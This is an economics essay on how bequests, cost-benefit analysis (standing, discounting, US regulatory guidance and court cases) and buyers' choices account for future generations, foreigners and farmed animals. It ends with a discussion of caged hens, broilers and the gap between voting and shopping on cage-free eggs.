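Cigno, Komura and Luporini (2016), in *Self-enforcing family rules, marriage and the (non)neutrality of public intervention*, give a less extreme account. In their model, couples bargain with each other and follow family rules about looking after elderly parents. These families cancel out public policy in some cases but not in general. This is easier to believe, and it implies that governments can still help later generations through transfers.

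### People whom family concern misses

Even if people were strongly altruistic toward their descendants, bequests would leave out anyone whose ancestors had little to save. In the survey data that Choi and colleagues used, the median adult's family had about $52,000 in wealth including home equity, and only $16,000 without it. Many of these adults were years from retirement and would save more, but people also spend their savings in old age. A parent who owns nothing may love her children as much as an oil heiress does, but she has nothing to save for them, so her concern for them won't affect the price of oil.

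Concern for one's own descendants also doesn't protect other people's descendants. Suppose a factory owner can save $1 million by dumping solvent that will ruin a town's groundwater in fifty years. She leaves the million to her grandchildren, who will live somewhere else. The town's 500 families care just as much about their own grandchildren, but each can spare only $1,000, so together they can offer her $500,000 to stop, half of what she saves by dumping. If the law gave the families a right to clean water, she would have to buy their consent, and they might refuse far more than $1 million.

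Depletion works the same way. An owner can sell her oil, leave her children the proceeds and believe she has provided for the future. Her heirs can buy whatever replaces oil, while people who inherit nothing have to pay the higher price out of their wages. Some of them had parents who could have left them something and chose not to, and under American state laws a stepchild gets nothing if the stepparent dies without a will.

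### Evidence that would revive the dynastic view

Altruism may describe some families well. In *Risk-Sharing, Altruism, and the Factor Structure of Consumption* (1991), Hayashi, Altonji and Kotlikoff could not reject it for a subset of the families they studied. If researchers could identify such families in advance and show that they own much of the world's land and minerals, the dynastic view could hold where it matters most for conservation, even though most people leave small bequests.

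With better records, researchers could also test McGarry's objection to the one-dollar test by following families until both parents had died, adding up every gift and bequest, and comparing the total with each child's lifetime earnings. A response of 80 or 90 cents on the dollar would overturn the earlier findings, while one close to 13 cents would show that uncertainty about children's incomes was not the main reason for the shortfall.

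To learn whether families act for more distant descendants, economists could study a law that raises taxes only on people born after a certain date, set late enough that no one's children would pay. If grandparents saved more when the law passed and childless people of the same age and wealth did not, the grandparents' concern would extend at least two generations ahead. Economists could also compare forest owners. A childless owner can sell standing timber to someone younger, so she has as much financial reason to leave it standing as an owner with grandchildren. If owners with grandchildren still cut more slowly, concern for family would be conserving trees that the market alone would not.

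## Whose gains and losses cost-benefit analysis counts

Families mostly provide for heirs they know, so people whose ancestors had little to leave may need a government to protect them. Economists usually advise governments to compare the costs and benefits of a rule before making it. Cost-benefit analysis does this by imitating a market. The analyst estimates what each person who gains would pay for the policy and what each person who loses would accept as compensation. The policy passes if the total gains exceed the total losses.

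In the earlier example, a factory owner dumps solvent into a town's groundwater. The dumping passes a cost-benefit test if the analyst treats clean water as something the families would have to buy, but it may fail if she treats the water as already theirs.

A cost-benefit analyst has to decide whose gains and losses to count, whereas in a real market anyone with money can buy. She might count only the families in the town now, or also the people who will live there in fifty years, a village across the border that uses the same groundwater, and the fish. Everyone she counts has standing, but that alone may not help them much, since the tenth villager in the grain market would have standing in any analysis and could still starve.

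### Who belongs on the list

Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, complained that analysts had paid too little attention to whose gains and losses they count. Their hard cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals. They described four ways to give a party standing: letting it take part in the decision, counting its preferences if it has meaningful ones, counting its welfare if it cannot express preferences, or having somebody it did not choose represent it.

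Foreigners usually can't vote, but an analyst could ask about their preferences. A hen has welfare, and experiments can reveal some of her preferences. Someone who will be born in 2150 has no preferences yet, so an analyst has to predict their welfare or let a living person speak for them. A marsh may have no welfare, in which case an analyst can only rely on a representative, like the guardians some countries appoint for rivers. Whittington and MacRae thought these problems might require a different group of experts, or experts and politicians working together.

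Trumbull (1990), in *Who Has Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, tried to settle particular cases from the value assumptions behind the method. He argued that cost-benefit analysis is useful only if people broadly agree that those assumptions are legitimate. This approach is more disciplined than deciding case by case, but it may give very little weight to animals and the unborn. If the basic assumption is that benefits equal what people would pay, a strict reading would count them only to the extent that living people who care about them would pay on their behalf.

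Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, found that most government agencies give analysts only vague or permissive guidance on whose gains and losses to count. Their framework covers where the boundary of the jurisdiction lies, which people inside it count, and which of those people's preferences count. The boundary largely determines whether foreigners abroad count. Among people inside it, undocumented residents are a hard case. The question about preferences concerns examples such as a taste for a harmful addictive drug, or moral feelings about how other people behave.

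The framework fits foreigners better than it fits the unborn or animals. A child born in Ohio in 2150 will live inside the boundary, but that doesn't settle whether an analyst should count her now. Hens in Ohio also live inside it, but if only people have standing, the hens' treatment matters to the analysis only if somebody dislikes it and the analyst counts that dislike.

### Animals without money

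In *The Economic Standing of Animals*, Leitzel and Shaikh (2024) ask what would happen if analysts counted farm animals directly. They note that babies, like animals, can't pay for anything or explain what they want, yet adults make reasonable guesses about their interests. But animals would enter the analysis as a huge number of very poor participants. The United States alone has more than 1.7 billion meat chickens alive at any one time.

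In an example with invented numbers, a farm has 100,000 hens. Giving them more room would cost people $200,000 a year, and people who care about hens would pay $50,000 for it. Crowding the hens further would save $200,000 but cause distress that the same people value at $50,000. Each hen would then need better feed and veterinary care, costing $3 a year, to be as well off as before.

| Proposal | Net effect on people | Amount the hens add | If only people count | If hens count too |
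|---|---|---|---|---|
| More room | −$150,000 | $0, because they cannot pay | Fails | Fails |
| Less room | +$150,000 | −$300,000, the compensation they would need | Passes | Fails |

Standing therefore protects the hens from a worse life but does not improve the one they have. Leitzel and Shaikh call this a sort of status quo bias. They admit that nobody knows exactly what would compensate a hen for less space, but since the crowding is already severe, they doubt that people's savings would be enough.

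The result depends heavily on when analysts start counting hens. If they had started before farmers adopted intensive methods, the same bias would have worked against those methods. Starting today protects only the conditions hens have now.

Some economists would give more weight to the gains and losses of poor people, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Leitzel and Shaikh think this would help animals, so they expect that giving animals standing would at least keep their situation from getting worse. But a weight multiplies an amount of money, and an animal's amount is zero until the analyst finds something it can pay with.

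Researchers have measured how much less pigs eat when they have to work harder for each portion, which indicates how much effort food is worth to them. Suppose a similar experiment shows that a hen, who eats $10 of feed a year, would give up 50 cents' worth of it for more room. The 100,000 hens would then add $50,000 to the $50,000 in benefits from people, bringing the total to half the cost. If each dollar of the hens' benefit counted as more than three dollars, the benefits of the extra room would exceed its cost.

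Choosing the weight is harder. One common formula divides a typical income by the party's own income and raises the result to the power of 1.4, so a dollar counts about 2.6 times as much for someone with half the typical income. For a hen living on $10 a year and a typical human income of $50,000, the weight is about 150,000. Almost any improvement for hens would then pass a cost-benefit test, whatever it cost people. The formula assumes that a dollar's worth of feed does as much for a hen as for an equally poor human, which we can't check by comparing incomes. Leitzel and Shaikh accept that comparing welfare between species is hard.

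### Discounting harm to future people

Cost-benefit analysts often count future people without arguing for their inclusion. According to *The Social Discount Rate*, analysts have traditionally made no distinction between current and future citizens. They count a harm in 2126 whoever suffers it, but then use the discount rate to reduce its weight. The table shows how much $1 million of future harm counts today.

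| Discount rate | Harm in 50 years | Harm in 100 years | Harm in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $372,000 | $138,000 | $19,000 |
| 3% | $228,000 | $52,000 | $2,700 |
| 7% | $34,000 | $1,150 | $1.33 |

In *G.B. v. USEPA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lists the government's three reasons for discounting: investments usually earn a return, people value extra consumption less as they consume more, and people generally prefer to consume sooner.

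The argument from investment is strong when the returns reach the people harmed. Suppose preventing $1 million of harm in 100 years would cost $10,000 today. If the government instead invested the $10,000 at 7 percent, it would have about $8.7 million by then, enough to compensate the victims eight times over. At 2 percent it would have only $72,000, so preventing the harm would be much better. But the analysis does not require anyone to invest the money, and a later government could spend the fund on something else.

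Economic growth is a different reason for discounting future losses. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people in a century will be about seven times richer, and losing $100 will matter less to them than to people today. This reason does not apply if depletion or disaster makes them poorer. It is also weak if the average person becomes rich but the harm falls on those who remain poor.

Impatience is the least convincing of the three. It may explain why a woman wants her own holiday this year instead of next, but not why her holiday should matter more than the health of someone born after her death.

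Britain's official rate shows how these reasons combine. As Cordes (2026) explains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, it uses the formula:

discount rate = impatience + (how fast extra money loses value as people get richer × growth)

The British discount rate adds 1.5 percent for impatience to the 2 percent growth rate multiplied by 1, the figure for how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. At the resulting 3.5 percent, $1 million of harm in 100 years counts as about $32,000 today, less than a quarter of the $138,000 it would count as at 2 percent, without impatience. Railton's objection to discounting welfare applies to the 1.5 percent.

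Lawyers disagree about how serious a problem discounting is. Sunstein and Rowell say that it applies to the money people would spend on reducing risks, not to lives or health as such. They think that refusing to discount would often hurt future generations, and that what the living owe them needs a separate analysis. Kysar, in *Discounting . . . on Stilts*, objects that analysts have already settled what the living owe when they choose a discount rate, before any separate analysis begins. Samida and Weisbach cite Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling's comparison of one death today with a billion deaths in 500 years. If an analyst gives every death the same dollar value and discounts at 5 percent, the single death counts for more.

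Sunstein and Rowell are right that discounting money does not have to imply contempt for future lives. But the separate analysis they want has to affect the decision, because Kysar's criticism holds if officials look only at the total.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a lower rate for distant harms than for near ones. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. A harm of $1 million in 100 years is valued today at about $370,000 using 1 percent and about $1,150 using 7 percent. The average is about $185,000, which is what a rate of 1.7 percent would give. For a harm next year, the same averaging gives a rate of 3.9 percent. The rate is lower for the distant harm because the 1 percent value accounts for nearly all of the average.

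### Circular A-4

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US agencies how to carry out cost-benefit analyses. Cordes recounts that OMB's first guidelines used a discount rate of 10 percent, which it cut to 7 percent in 1992. In 2003 it issued Circular A-4, under which agencies report results at both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate reflects people's choices between consuming now and later, and the higher one reflects returns on private investment.

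In April 2023 the Biden administration proposed a single discount rate of 1.7 percent for most analyses. Bergeson and Hutton note that the final version, which set the rate at 2 percent, used almost the same method as in 2003 to estimate it, but with newer numbers. Interest rates had been low for years.

Blomquist (2025), one of the nine experts who reviewed the draft, compares their comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. Several thought the draft's discount rate of 1.7 percent implied more precision than anyone had. Christina Romer argued that expansionary monetary policy had held interest rates down for much of the previous fifteen years, and Blomquist pointed out that many people face much higher rates than the government does. He sees a near consensus for about 3 percent, but the comments he quotes show more disagreement than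 that. Kenneth Gillingham recommended 2 percent, Romer favored 2 to 3 percent, and Kip Viscusi suggested 2 percent with results at 3 percent alongside. Raising the rate from 2 to 3 percent cuts the present value of harm a century away by more than 60 percent.

The draft also let agencies give extra weight in their main results to gains and losses among the poor, using the power of 1.4 from the hen example. Almost all the reviewers wanted the main results unweighted. Some said the weights rested on disputed evidence and would hide value judgments inside a single number. Others pointed out that agencies already value a small reduction in the risk of death equally for everyone, so adding weights could count a poor person's poverty twice. An analysis of road safety, for example, already counts a penniless man as much as a banker, which does more for him than a real market would. Equitable Growth's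 *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends weighting as a feasible way to overcome bias against people with low incomes.

OMB's final version of Circular A-4, issued in November 2023, kept the weighting, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Agencies had to use it for proposed rules from March 2024. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that some experts question whether the revocation was legal.

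The 2003 circular is the guidance in force in late 2026. It requires discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, as OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, confirms in *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*. OIRA uses only 7 percent for its own running total of regulatory costs and savings.

### Damage in other countries

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and most of the damage from American emissions happens outside the United States. Under the 2003 circular, agencies focus on American citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 version let them include worldwide effects in the main analysis in some cases. The Biden administration estimated the worldwide damage at $190 a ton, as Chemnick (2025) reports in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

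Suppose a tenth of that damage, or $19, falls on Americans, and a rule would cut emissions at a cost of $60 a ton. The rule passes if the analysis counts damage to everyone and fails if it counts only damage to Americans. Suppose also that the world consists of ten equal countries that each count only their own damage. None would pay $60 to save itself $19, but if all ten cut a ton, each would pay $60 and avoid $190 in damage.

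As part of his case for a global estimate, Gillingham told OMB that a simple domestic figure could mislead even about American interests because it ignores how other countries respond. Viscusi replied that US policy should reflect the preferences of US citizens and is not meant to promote the world's welfare. Both arguments are about what is good for Americans, and Gillingham's depends on whether American cuts lead other countries to make their own.

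As a compromise, Cordes suggested counting foreigners' losses by what Americans would pay to prevent them, up to the full global figure. Foreigners would still have no standing of their own, because only Americans' willingness to pay would count. William Pizer, another reviewer, would measure effects abroad by what the people affected would pay. That gives them standing, but a flood in a poor country would count for much less than the same flood in a rich one.

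The Trump administration went further than returning to a domestic estimate. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), it told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law requires, to count only domestic effects unless the law requires more, and not to put a dollar value on the damage. Clark, then the acting head of regulatory review, argued that the estimates were so uncertain that they would mislead the public. He listed the discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all among the uncertainties. The reporter Lisa Friedman quotes the economist Michael Greenstone, who helped develop the measure, as saying that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

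Clark is right that the estimates are uncertain, but leaving them out has the same effect on the total as estimating the damage at zero. At a 7 percent discount rate, $1 million of harm in a century still counts as $1,150, while harm with no dollar value counts as nothing. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), which covers loosening rules for oil and gas wells, gives the projected economic gain in dollars and the increase in emissions in a separate table. To compare the two, readers have to decide for themselves how many dollars a ton of pollution is worth.

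### G.B. v. EPA

The US National Environmental Policy Act makes each generation a trustee of the environment for the next, but the Supreme Court has held that nobody can enforce this provision, according to Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* (2022).

In 2023, eighteen children in California went to court, arguing that discounting leads the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases too weakly and that this unconstitutionally discriminates against children. They wanted the courts to stop the government from using any discount rate above zero for climate damage. The Ninth Circuit rejected their appeal in April 2026 because they lacked legal standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of injury the law requires, one that the policy caused and a court could remedy.

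On discrimination, the court said that children are also consumers today. They hold jobs, eat in restaurants and buy video games, so a preference for present consumption favors them as well as adults. The economist Joseph Stiglitz had submitted a statement that discounting disproportionately affects children and future generations. The court answered "Perhaps," but said that the Constitution forbids the government from harming a group on purpose, and that an unequal effect alone does not prove intent.

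The court also found the link between discounting and the children's injuries too speculative. Discounting could weaken a climate rule and add to warming only if the EPA considered a new rule, discounted its benefits and relied on the result. Clark's memo made each of those steps less likely, so the government's decision to stop valuing climate damage helped it defeat a claim that it valued that damage too low. The court said that declaring discounting unconstitutional would not, by itself, reduce anyone's injuries.

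The judges did not decide whether discounting is fair or whether future generations should count as children under the law. Their point about children buying things today is sound, but it would not apply to people born in 2100, because they gain nothing from a preference for present consumption.

### What analysis can settle

The EPA's economic guidelines, which the Ninth Circuit quotes, state that the choice of how to weigh present and future welfare "cannot be made on economic grounds alone." Even with perfect information about prices, growth and preferences, an analyst could not determine whether gains and losses to hens or foreigners should count.

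Cost-benefit analysis has a deeper problem with distant generations, because any policy eventually changes who is born, as Crespi (2011) points out in *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. A new rail line changes where people live and whom they meet, so after a few generations a different set of people exists. Analysts usually measure how much a policy helps or harms each person, but they cannot do this for someone who would never have existed without the railway. Crespi thinks this may be fatal to cost-benefit analysis. Analysts could instead estimate how well off future people will be, whoever they are. But they would then be measuring total or average welfare instead of willingness to pay, and would have to decide whether a larger population is better than a smaller, happier one.

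Analysts can still show how much a result depends on standing. Romer wanted agencies to publish costs and benefits year by year, so that anyone could apply a different discount rate. Agencies could also show whether a rule passes with and without counting people abroad. Leitzel and Shaikh propose that every analysis of a policy affecting animals report roughly how many animals the policy would help or harm, and how valuable those effects would have to be to change the result. In the hen example, more room costs $150,000 more than people would pay for it, so the change passes if the extra room is worth at least $1.50 a year to each hen. Experiments could help show whether it is worth that much to a hen, but voters or officials would still have to decide whether to count the benefit to hens.

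## Industrial animal farming and what buyers' concern changes

An egg farmer has to decide how much room to give each hen, whether or not an analyst counts the hens' welfare. She competes with other farmers to sell eggs cheaply. Room matters to her if it changes how many eggs the hens lay, or if buyers will pay more for eggs from hens with better lives.

Her decision affects a very large number of animals. Leitzel and Shaikh report that American farms slaughter more than 9 billion meat chickens a year, usually at about six weeks old. Worldwide, people kill more than 70 billion land animals for food each year, about nine for every human. About 99 percent of farmed land animals in the United States live on factory farms. In the EU, 135 million of about 390 million laying hens lived in cages in 2025, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

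### How competition crowds hens

Suppose a barn costs $60,000 a year to run however many hens live in it, and each hen needs $12 worth of feed and other supplies. Crowded hens lay fewer eggs and are more likely to die, so the average number of eggs per hen falls.

| Hens in the barn | Housing cost per hen | Feed and supplies per hen | Eggs per hen | Cost of a dozen eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $6 | $12 | 300 | 72 cents |
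| 20,000 | $3 | $12 | 285 | 63 cents |
| 30,000 | $2 | $12 | 255 | 66 cents |

A farmer who goes from 10,000 hens to 20,000 loses 15 eggs per hen, worth about 80 cents, but saves $3 per hen in housing. The hens' discomfort affects her costs only through those 15 eggs. If competition brings the price down to 65 cents a dozen, a farmer who keeps 10,000 hens out of kindness loses $17,500 a year. She has to find buyers who will pay more, crowd her hens or give up farming.

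The American egg industry's guidelines allow as little as 67 square inches per caged hen, about seven-tenths of a sheet of letter paper. Cage-free barns usually provide 144 to 216 square inches. In 2015 the Coalition for Sustainable Egg Supply, a group of egg companies, universities and other organizations, published a comparison of housing systems on one commercial farm. On that farm, a dozen eggs cost about 36 percent more to produce in a cage-free barn than in ordinary cages.

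### Chickens bred for speed

Meat chickens, called broilers, live loose on the floor of a barn. Breeding has done more than crowding to make them cheap. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised a 2005 commercial breed on the same feed as two older lines that scientists had kept unchanged since 1957 and 1978. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed 0.9 kilograms on average, the 1978 birds 1.8 and the 2005 birds 4.2.

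According to US chicken industry figures, a broiler in 1925 took 112 days to reach 2.5 pounds and ate 4.7 pounds of feed for each pound it weighed. By 2020, a broiler took 47 days to reach 6.4 pounds and ate about 1.8 pounds of feed per pound. At 15 cents a pound, the feed for a pound of chicken would cost about 70 cents with the 1925 bird and 27 cents with the 2020 bird.

Many of these birds are too heavy for their legs. When researchers at the University of Bristol scored the walking of 51,000 British broilers at about 40 days old, more than a quarter walked badly and about 3 percent could hardly walk. Lameness seems to hurt. In an earlier experiment, lame broilers that could choose between two feeds ate more of the one with a painkiller than healthy birds did, and the lamest ate the most.

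Chickens also run out of space as they grow. EU law allows up to 42 kilograms of chicken per square meter, or about 17 birds of 2.5 kilograms, which gives each bird slightly less space than a sheet of A4 paper covers.

### When profit protects an animal

An owner loses money when an animal starves, freezes or is killed by a predator. Leitzel and Shaikh accept that factory farms protect animals well from predators and bad weather and mostly keep them from hunger and thirst. According to US industry figures, the share of broilers that die before slaughter fell from 18 percent in 1925 to about 5 percent in 2020. Cages can also reduce deaths. On the farm the egg coalition studied, more than twice as many hens died in the cage-free barn as in the cages, though farmers with more experience of cage-free barns tend to lose fewer hens.

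The parents of broilers are an exception even in feeding. They have the same huge appetite as their chicks but become too fat to breed well if they eat all they want. Farmers give them far less, so they are hungry for much of their lives.

With lameness, profit and welfare diverge sooner. A farmer loses money on a bird that cannot reach the feeder, but one that limps there still gains weight. If a new breed grows faster and only a few more birds die, the farmer makes more money even if many more are in pain. She also has no financial reason to pay a vet $100 to treat a chicken worth $5. Trimming hens' beaks without anesthetic, so that they injure each other less, is cheaper than giving them enough room.

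An owner decides how long an animal lives much as a forester decides when to fell a tree. She keeps a broiler chicken until another day's growth is worth less than the feed and space it requires, at about six weeks. Laying hens could live for several years, but farmers usually kill them before they are two, when they start to lay fewer eggs. Male chicks of laying breeds can't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries kill them on their first day. FarmingUK puts the number in the EU at about 330 million a year.

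### Californians' votes and their eggs

Buyers could act as proxies for hens by paying farmers to treat them better. California is a good place to see whether they do, because its residents have also voted on how farmers produce eggs. In 2008, 63 percent of voters chose to ban small cages for hens, when 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages, according to Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop*. In 2018, voters passed Proposition 12, which has banned the sale of eggs from any caged hen since January 2022.

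In *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) matched the 2018 vote with store sales in 18,837 voting precincts. About 62 percent of voters supported the ban, but only 15 percent of the eggs sold that year were cage-free. A dozen cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more on average.

Californians eat about 300 eggs each per year, roughly what one hen lays. At those prices, a shopper could have kept one hen out of a cage for about $34 a year. Most shoppers did not, but a majority of voters later supported a law that would make everyone buy cage-free eggs.

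### Why people vote one way and shop another

Vukina and colleagues think these choices can be consistent. In their model, every dozen eggs from caged hens bothers a person, whoever buys it. Let λ be how much each dozen bothers her, in dollars, d the extra price of a dozen cage-free eggs, and N the number of other people who buy a dozen from caged hens. Switching to cage-free eggs prevents one dozen, so she switches only if λ > d. A ban also prevents the other N dozen, so she votes for it if λ × (1 + N) > d.

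Suppose each dozen caged eggs sold causes her one cent of discomfort, and a thousand other people each buy a dozen. Switching on her own would cost her $1.37 and spare her one cent of discomfort. A ban would also cost her $1.37 but spare her about $10 of discomfort, so she buys caged eggs and votes to ban them. Good treatment of hens is a shared good, like the well that eight couples would not each pay for, because everyone who cares about it benefits no matter who pays.

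The gap between votes and purchases was wider where cage-free eggs cost more, as the model predicts. This is weak support for the model, because higher prices would put off shoppers under almost any explanation. The model also predicts a wider gap in a larger market, but a single statewide vote cannot test this.

An earlier experiment did test it. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) offered people real snacks for real money. Participants could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Then they voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

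In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk reports that about 80 percent of those who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban it. The gap between shopping and voting therefore cannot arise only because vegans and others who do not buy eggs vote for bans. But the gap was larger in the small groups, the opposite of what the shared-good explanation predicts. This result also counts against the theory that people in large electorates vote to express their values because one vote will hardly change the result.

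The experiment does not entirely refute the shared-good explanation. Even fifty cookies use very few eggs, so neither group could do much for hens, whereas Proposition 12 covered about 12 billion eggs a year. But the experiment tested the explanation directly, and the result was in the opposite direction from the one it predicts.

Confusing labels explain part of the gap between support for the ban and the market share of snacks made with cage-free eggs. Leitzel and Shaikh point out that "cage-free" eggs can come from factory farms and that "free range" mostly guarantees little about welfare. Shoppers can't taste how a hen lived, so those misled by a label never find out. When the experimenters made it clear which eggs were in each cookie, the gap shrank but was still 15 to 20 percentage points.

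Voters may also expect someone else, such as farmers, to pay, since a ballot does not show prices. But people in the experiment voted for the ban just after seeing both prices, so ignorance of the cost cannot be the whole explanation. However, between 22 and 43 percent of those who had bought a cookie before the ban avoided paying by buying none afterwards.

Lusk and his coauthors were left with the possibility that people have different preferences as citizens and as shoppers, which mostly restates the gap. Labels and cost avoidance each explain some of it. The shared-good explanation remains plausible for a state of 40 million people, but nobody has confirmed it there.

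### What buyers will pay

People usually tell researchers they would pay more for animal welfare than they pay in stores. Norwood (2012), in *The private provision of animal‐friendly eggs and pork*, noted that surveys and experiments imply cage-free eggs should be profitable, while grocery store purchases do not. Vukina and colleagues cite a comparison by Lai and Yue, who used store records to estimate what shoppers pay for various kinds of eggs. Their estimate for organic eggs matched the experiments, but their estimates for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs were significantly lower. People may exaggerate their concern for hens when a researcher is watching.

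The average amount buyers would pay can also mislead. In *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices*, Lusk (2018) had more than 2,000 American egg buyers make a series of simulated store choices and found that they differed greatly in what they would pay for cage-free eggs. If one shopper in seven would pay $3 extra for a dozen and the rest would pay nothing extra, the average is 43 cents, but a store that charged 43 cents extra would still sell cage-free eggs to only one shopper in seven.

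The same pattern appears with other causes. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people about donating to causes and supporting government action on them. Between 10 and 25 percent supported government action but would not donate, according to AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*.

### Company pledges and state laws

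Specialty eggs, which include cage-free eggs, made up 3.8 percent of the American market in January 2010 (Bovay and Sumner, 2013). By 2024, about 40 percent of the country's laying hens, or roughly 120 million birds, were cage-free. Individual shoppers probably caused only a small part of this change.

Animal welfare groups pressed large companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. McDonald's promised in 2015 to do so in its American restaurants within ten years and reported success about two years early. Walmart made a similar promise for 2025 and missed it. Campaigners can threaten a company's reputation on behalf of hens, which have no leverage of their own. A manager who changes one contract affects more hens than thousands of shoppers do.

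Laws have had a large effect too. California and several other states have cage-free laws, and California's 12 billion eggs a year alone require about 40 million hens, a third of the cage-free total. Nobody can say exactly how many of the remaining hens are cage-free because of pledges, since companies that sell in those states would have had to change some of their suppliers anyway.

Proposition 12 also covers pork. Sows elsewhere often spend their pregnancies in crates of about 14 square feet, too narrow to turn around in. California requires at least 24, according to Animal Wellness Action and the Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026). Pork producers argued that one state should not set rules for farms in others, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023.

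They then turned to Congress. The farm bill that the House passed in April 2026 included a provision to cancel California's pork rules for pigs raised in other states, but the Senate committee's version left it out. Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, interviewed a Missouri farmer who earns about 5 percent more for hogs he sells in California and feared losing that income. Wyant (2026), in *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0*, reported that livestock rules were still in dispute on December 4. Days later, committee leaders released an agreed text and urged Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Farm bill 2.0* (2026). The campaign group Humane World for Animals says in *Major victory* that the attempt to override California's rules has failed. Proposition 12 therefore remains in force, though a later Congress could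 try again.

### Europe's slow cage ban

In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023, after 1.4 million people signed a petition. It missed the deadline, and the campaigners sued. On November 25, 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission must publish a new timetable. But the Commission does not have to propose a ban, as The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) explains.

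The Commission was already preparing one for hens. A leaked draft would give farmers with cages twelve years to convert, possibly until 2040, and end the routine killing of male chicks after five years. FarmingUK expected the Commission to present it on December 9. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) reports that the Commission promises rules for pigs by July 2027 in its livestock strategy, but leaves out ducks and rabbits.

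According to the draft's estimates, production costs would rise by about 0.3 euro cents an egg and shoppers would pay about half a percent more. Protection this cheap is consistent with the bleak view that powerless parties keep only what costs others little. Broilers would be a harder test, because slower-growing birds need more feed and time in the barn, and people eat a lot of chicken.

### Lives that farming creates

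Farmers hatch chickens because people buy eggs and meat, so buyers influence how many animals live as well as how they live. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson built on this point in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs* (1992), where they counted animals' welfare along with people's and asked when it is better for a farm animal to exist.

Let w be an animal's welfare over its whole life, above zero if the life is worth living. Blackorby and Donaldson subtract a fixed critical level, c, from w, so an extra life improves the outcome only if w exceeds c. A farm with n animals then contributes n × (w − c), plus whatever people gain from it. Suppose a barn can hold 1,000 crowded chickens with a welfare of 1 each, or 400 with more room and a welfare of 2 each.

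| Critical level | 1,000 crowded chickens | 400 chickens with more room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 600 |
| 1.5 | −500 | 200 |

If any life worth living counts as a gain, the crowded barn is better for the animals overall. A higher critical level favors fewer chickens with better lives. But if crowded chickens have lives worse than no life at all, say −1 each, the crowded barn does harm at every level in the table, and the harm grows with each chicken.

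When someone stops eating chicken, farmers hatch fewer birds rather than sparing living ones. This is good if the lives of broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are bad, and may be a loss if they are good. The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood once rated farm animals' lives from −10 to 10, giving caged hens −8, cage-free hens 2 and broilers 3. By his ratings, people who avoid eggs from caged hens prevent misery, but those who avoid chicken prevent lives slightly worth living. These ratings are one person's judgments, and his score for broilers looks generous given how many are lame.

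The English reformer Henry Salt rejected this kind of reasoning in 1914 as "the logic of the larder." He argued that an animal that never exists cannot miss the life it might have had, so a farmer does an animal no favor by breeding it. This defeats the claim that pigs should be grateful for being bred for food. It is a weaker objection to Blackorby and Donaldson, who compare whole outcomes and do not need to say that any particular pig benefits from being born.

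Others object that creating an animal gives nobody permission to mistreat it. Parents who had a child to make her work in a mine could not defend themselves by saying her life was still worth living. Anyone who thinks animals have rights will find this objection decisive, whatever the effect on total welfare.

A more practical objection is that there is usually an option besides a crowded barn and no barn. If cage-free eggs cost half a percent more, people can have nearly as many hens with better lives, so the cage would not be justified even though a caged hen's life might be better than no life. A full count also has to include the hungry parent birds, the male chicks, and the wild animals that lived where farmers now grow feed.

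### Evidence that could change the answer

Buyers seem to represent animals' interests weakly when they shop and more strongly when they vote. If a state repealed a cage ban and cage-free eggs kept most of their sales, shoppers and company pledges would deserve more credit than they get here. If the cage-free share of sales fell back toward 15 percent, the law was the main reason for the higher sales. Researchers could also ask large groups to vote on moving thousands of real hens out of cages, and charge every voter a share of the cost as soon as the vote passed. A sharp fall in support would suggest that people vote for bans because they do not expect to pay.

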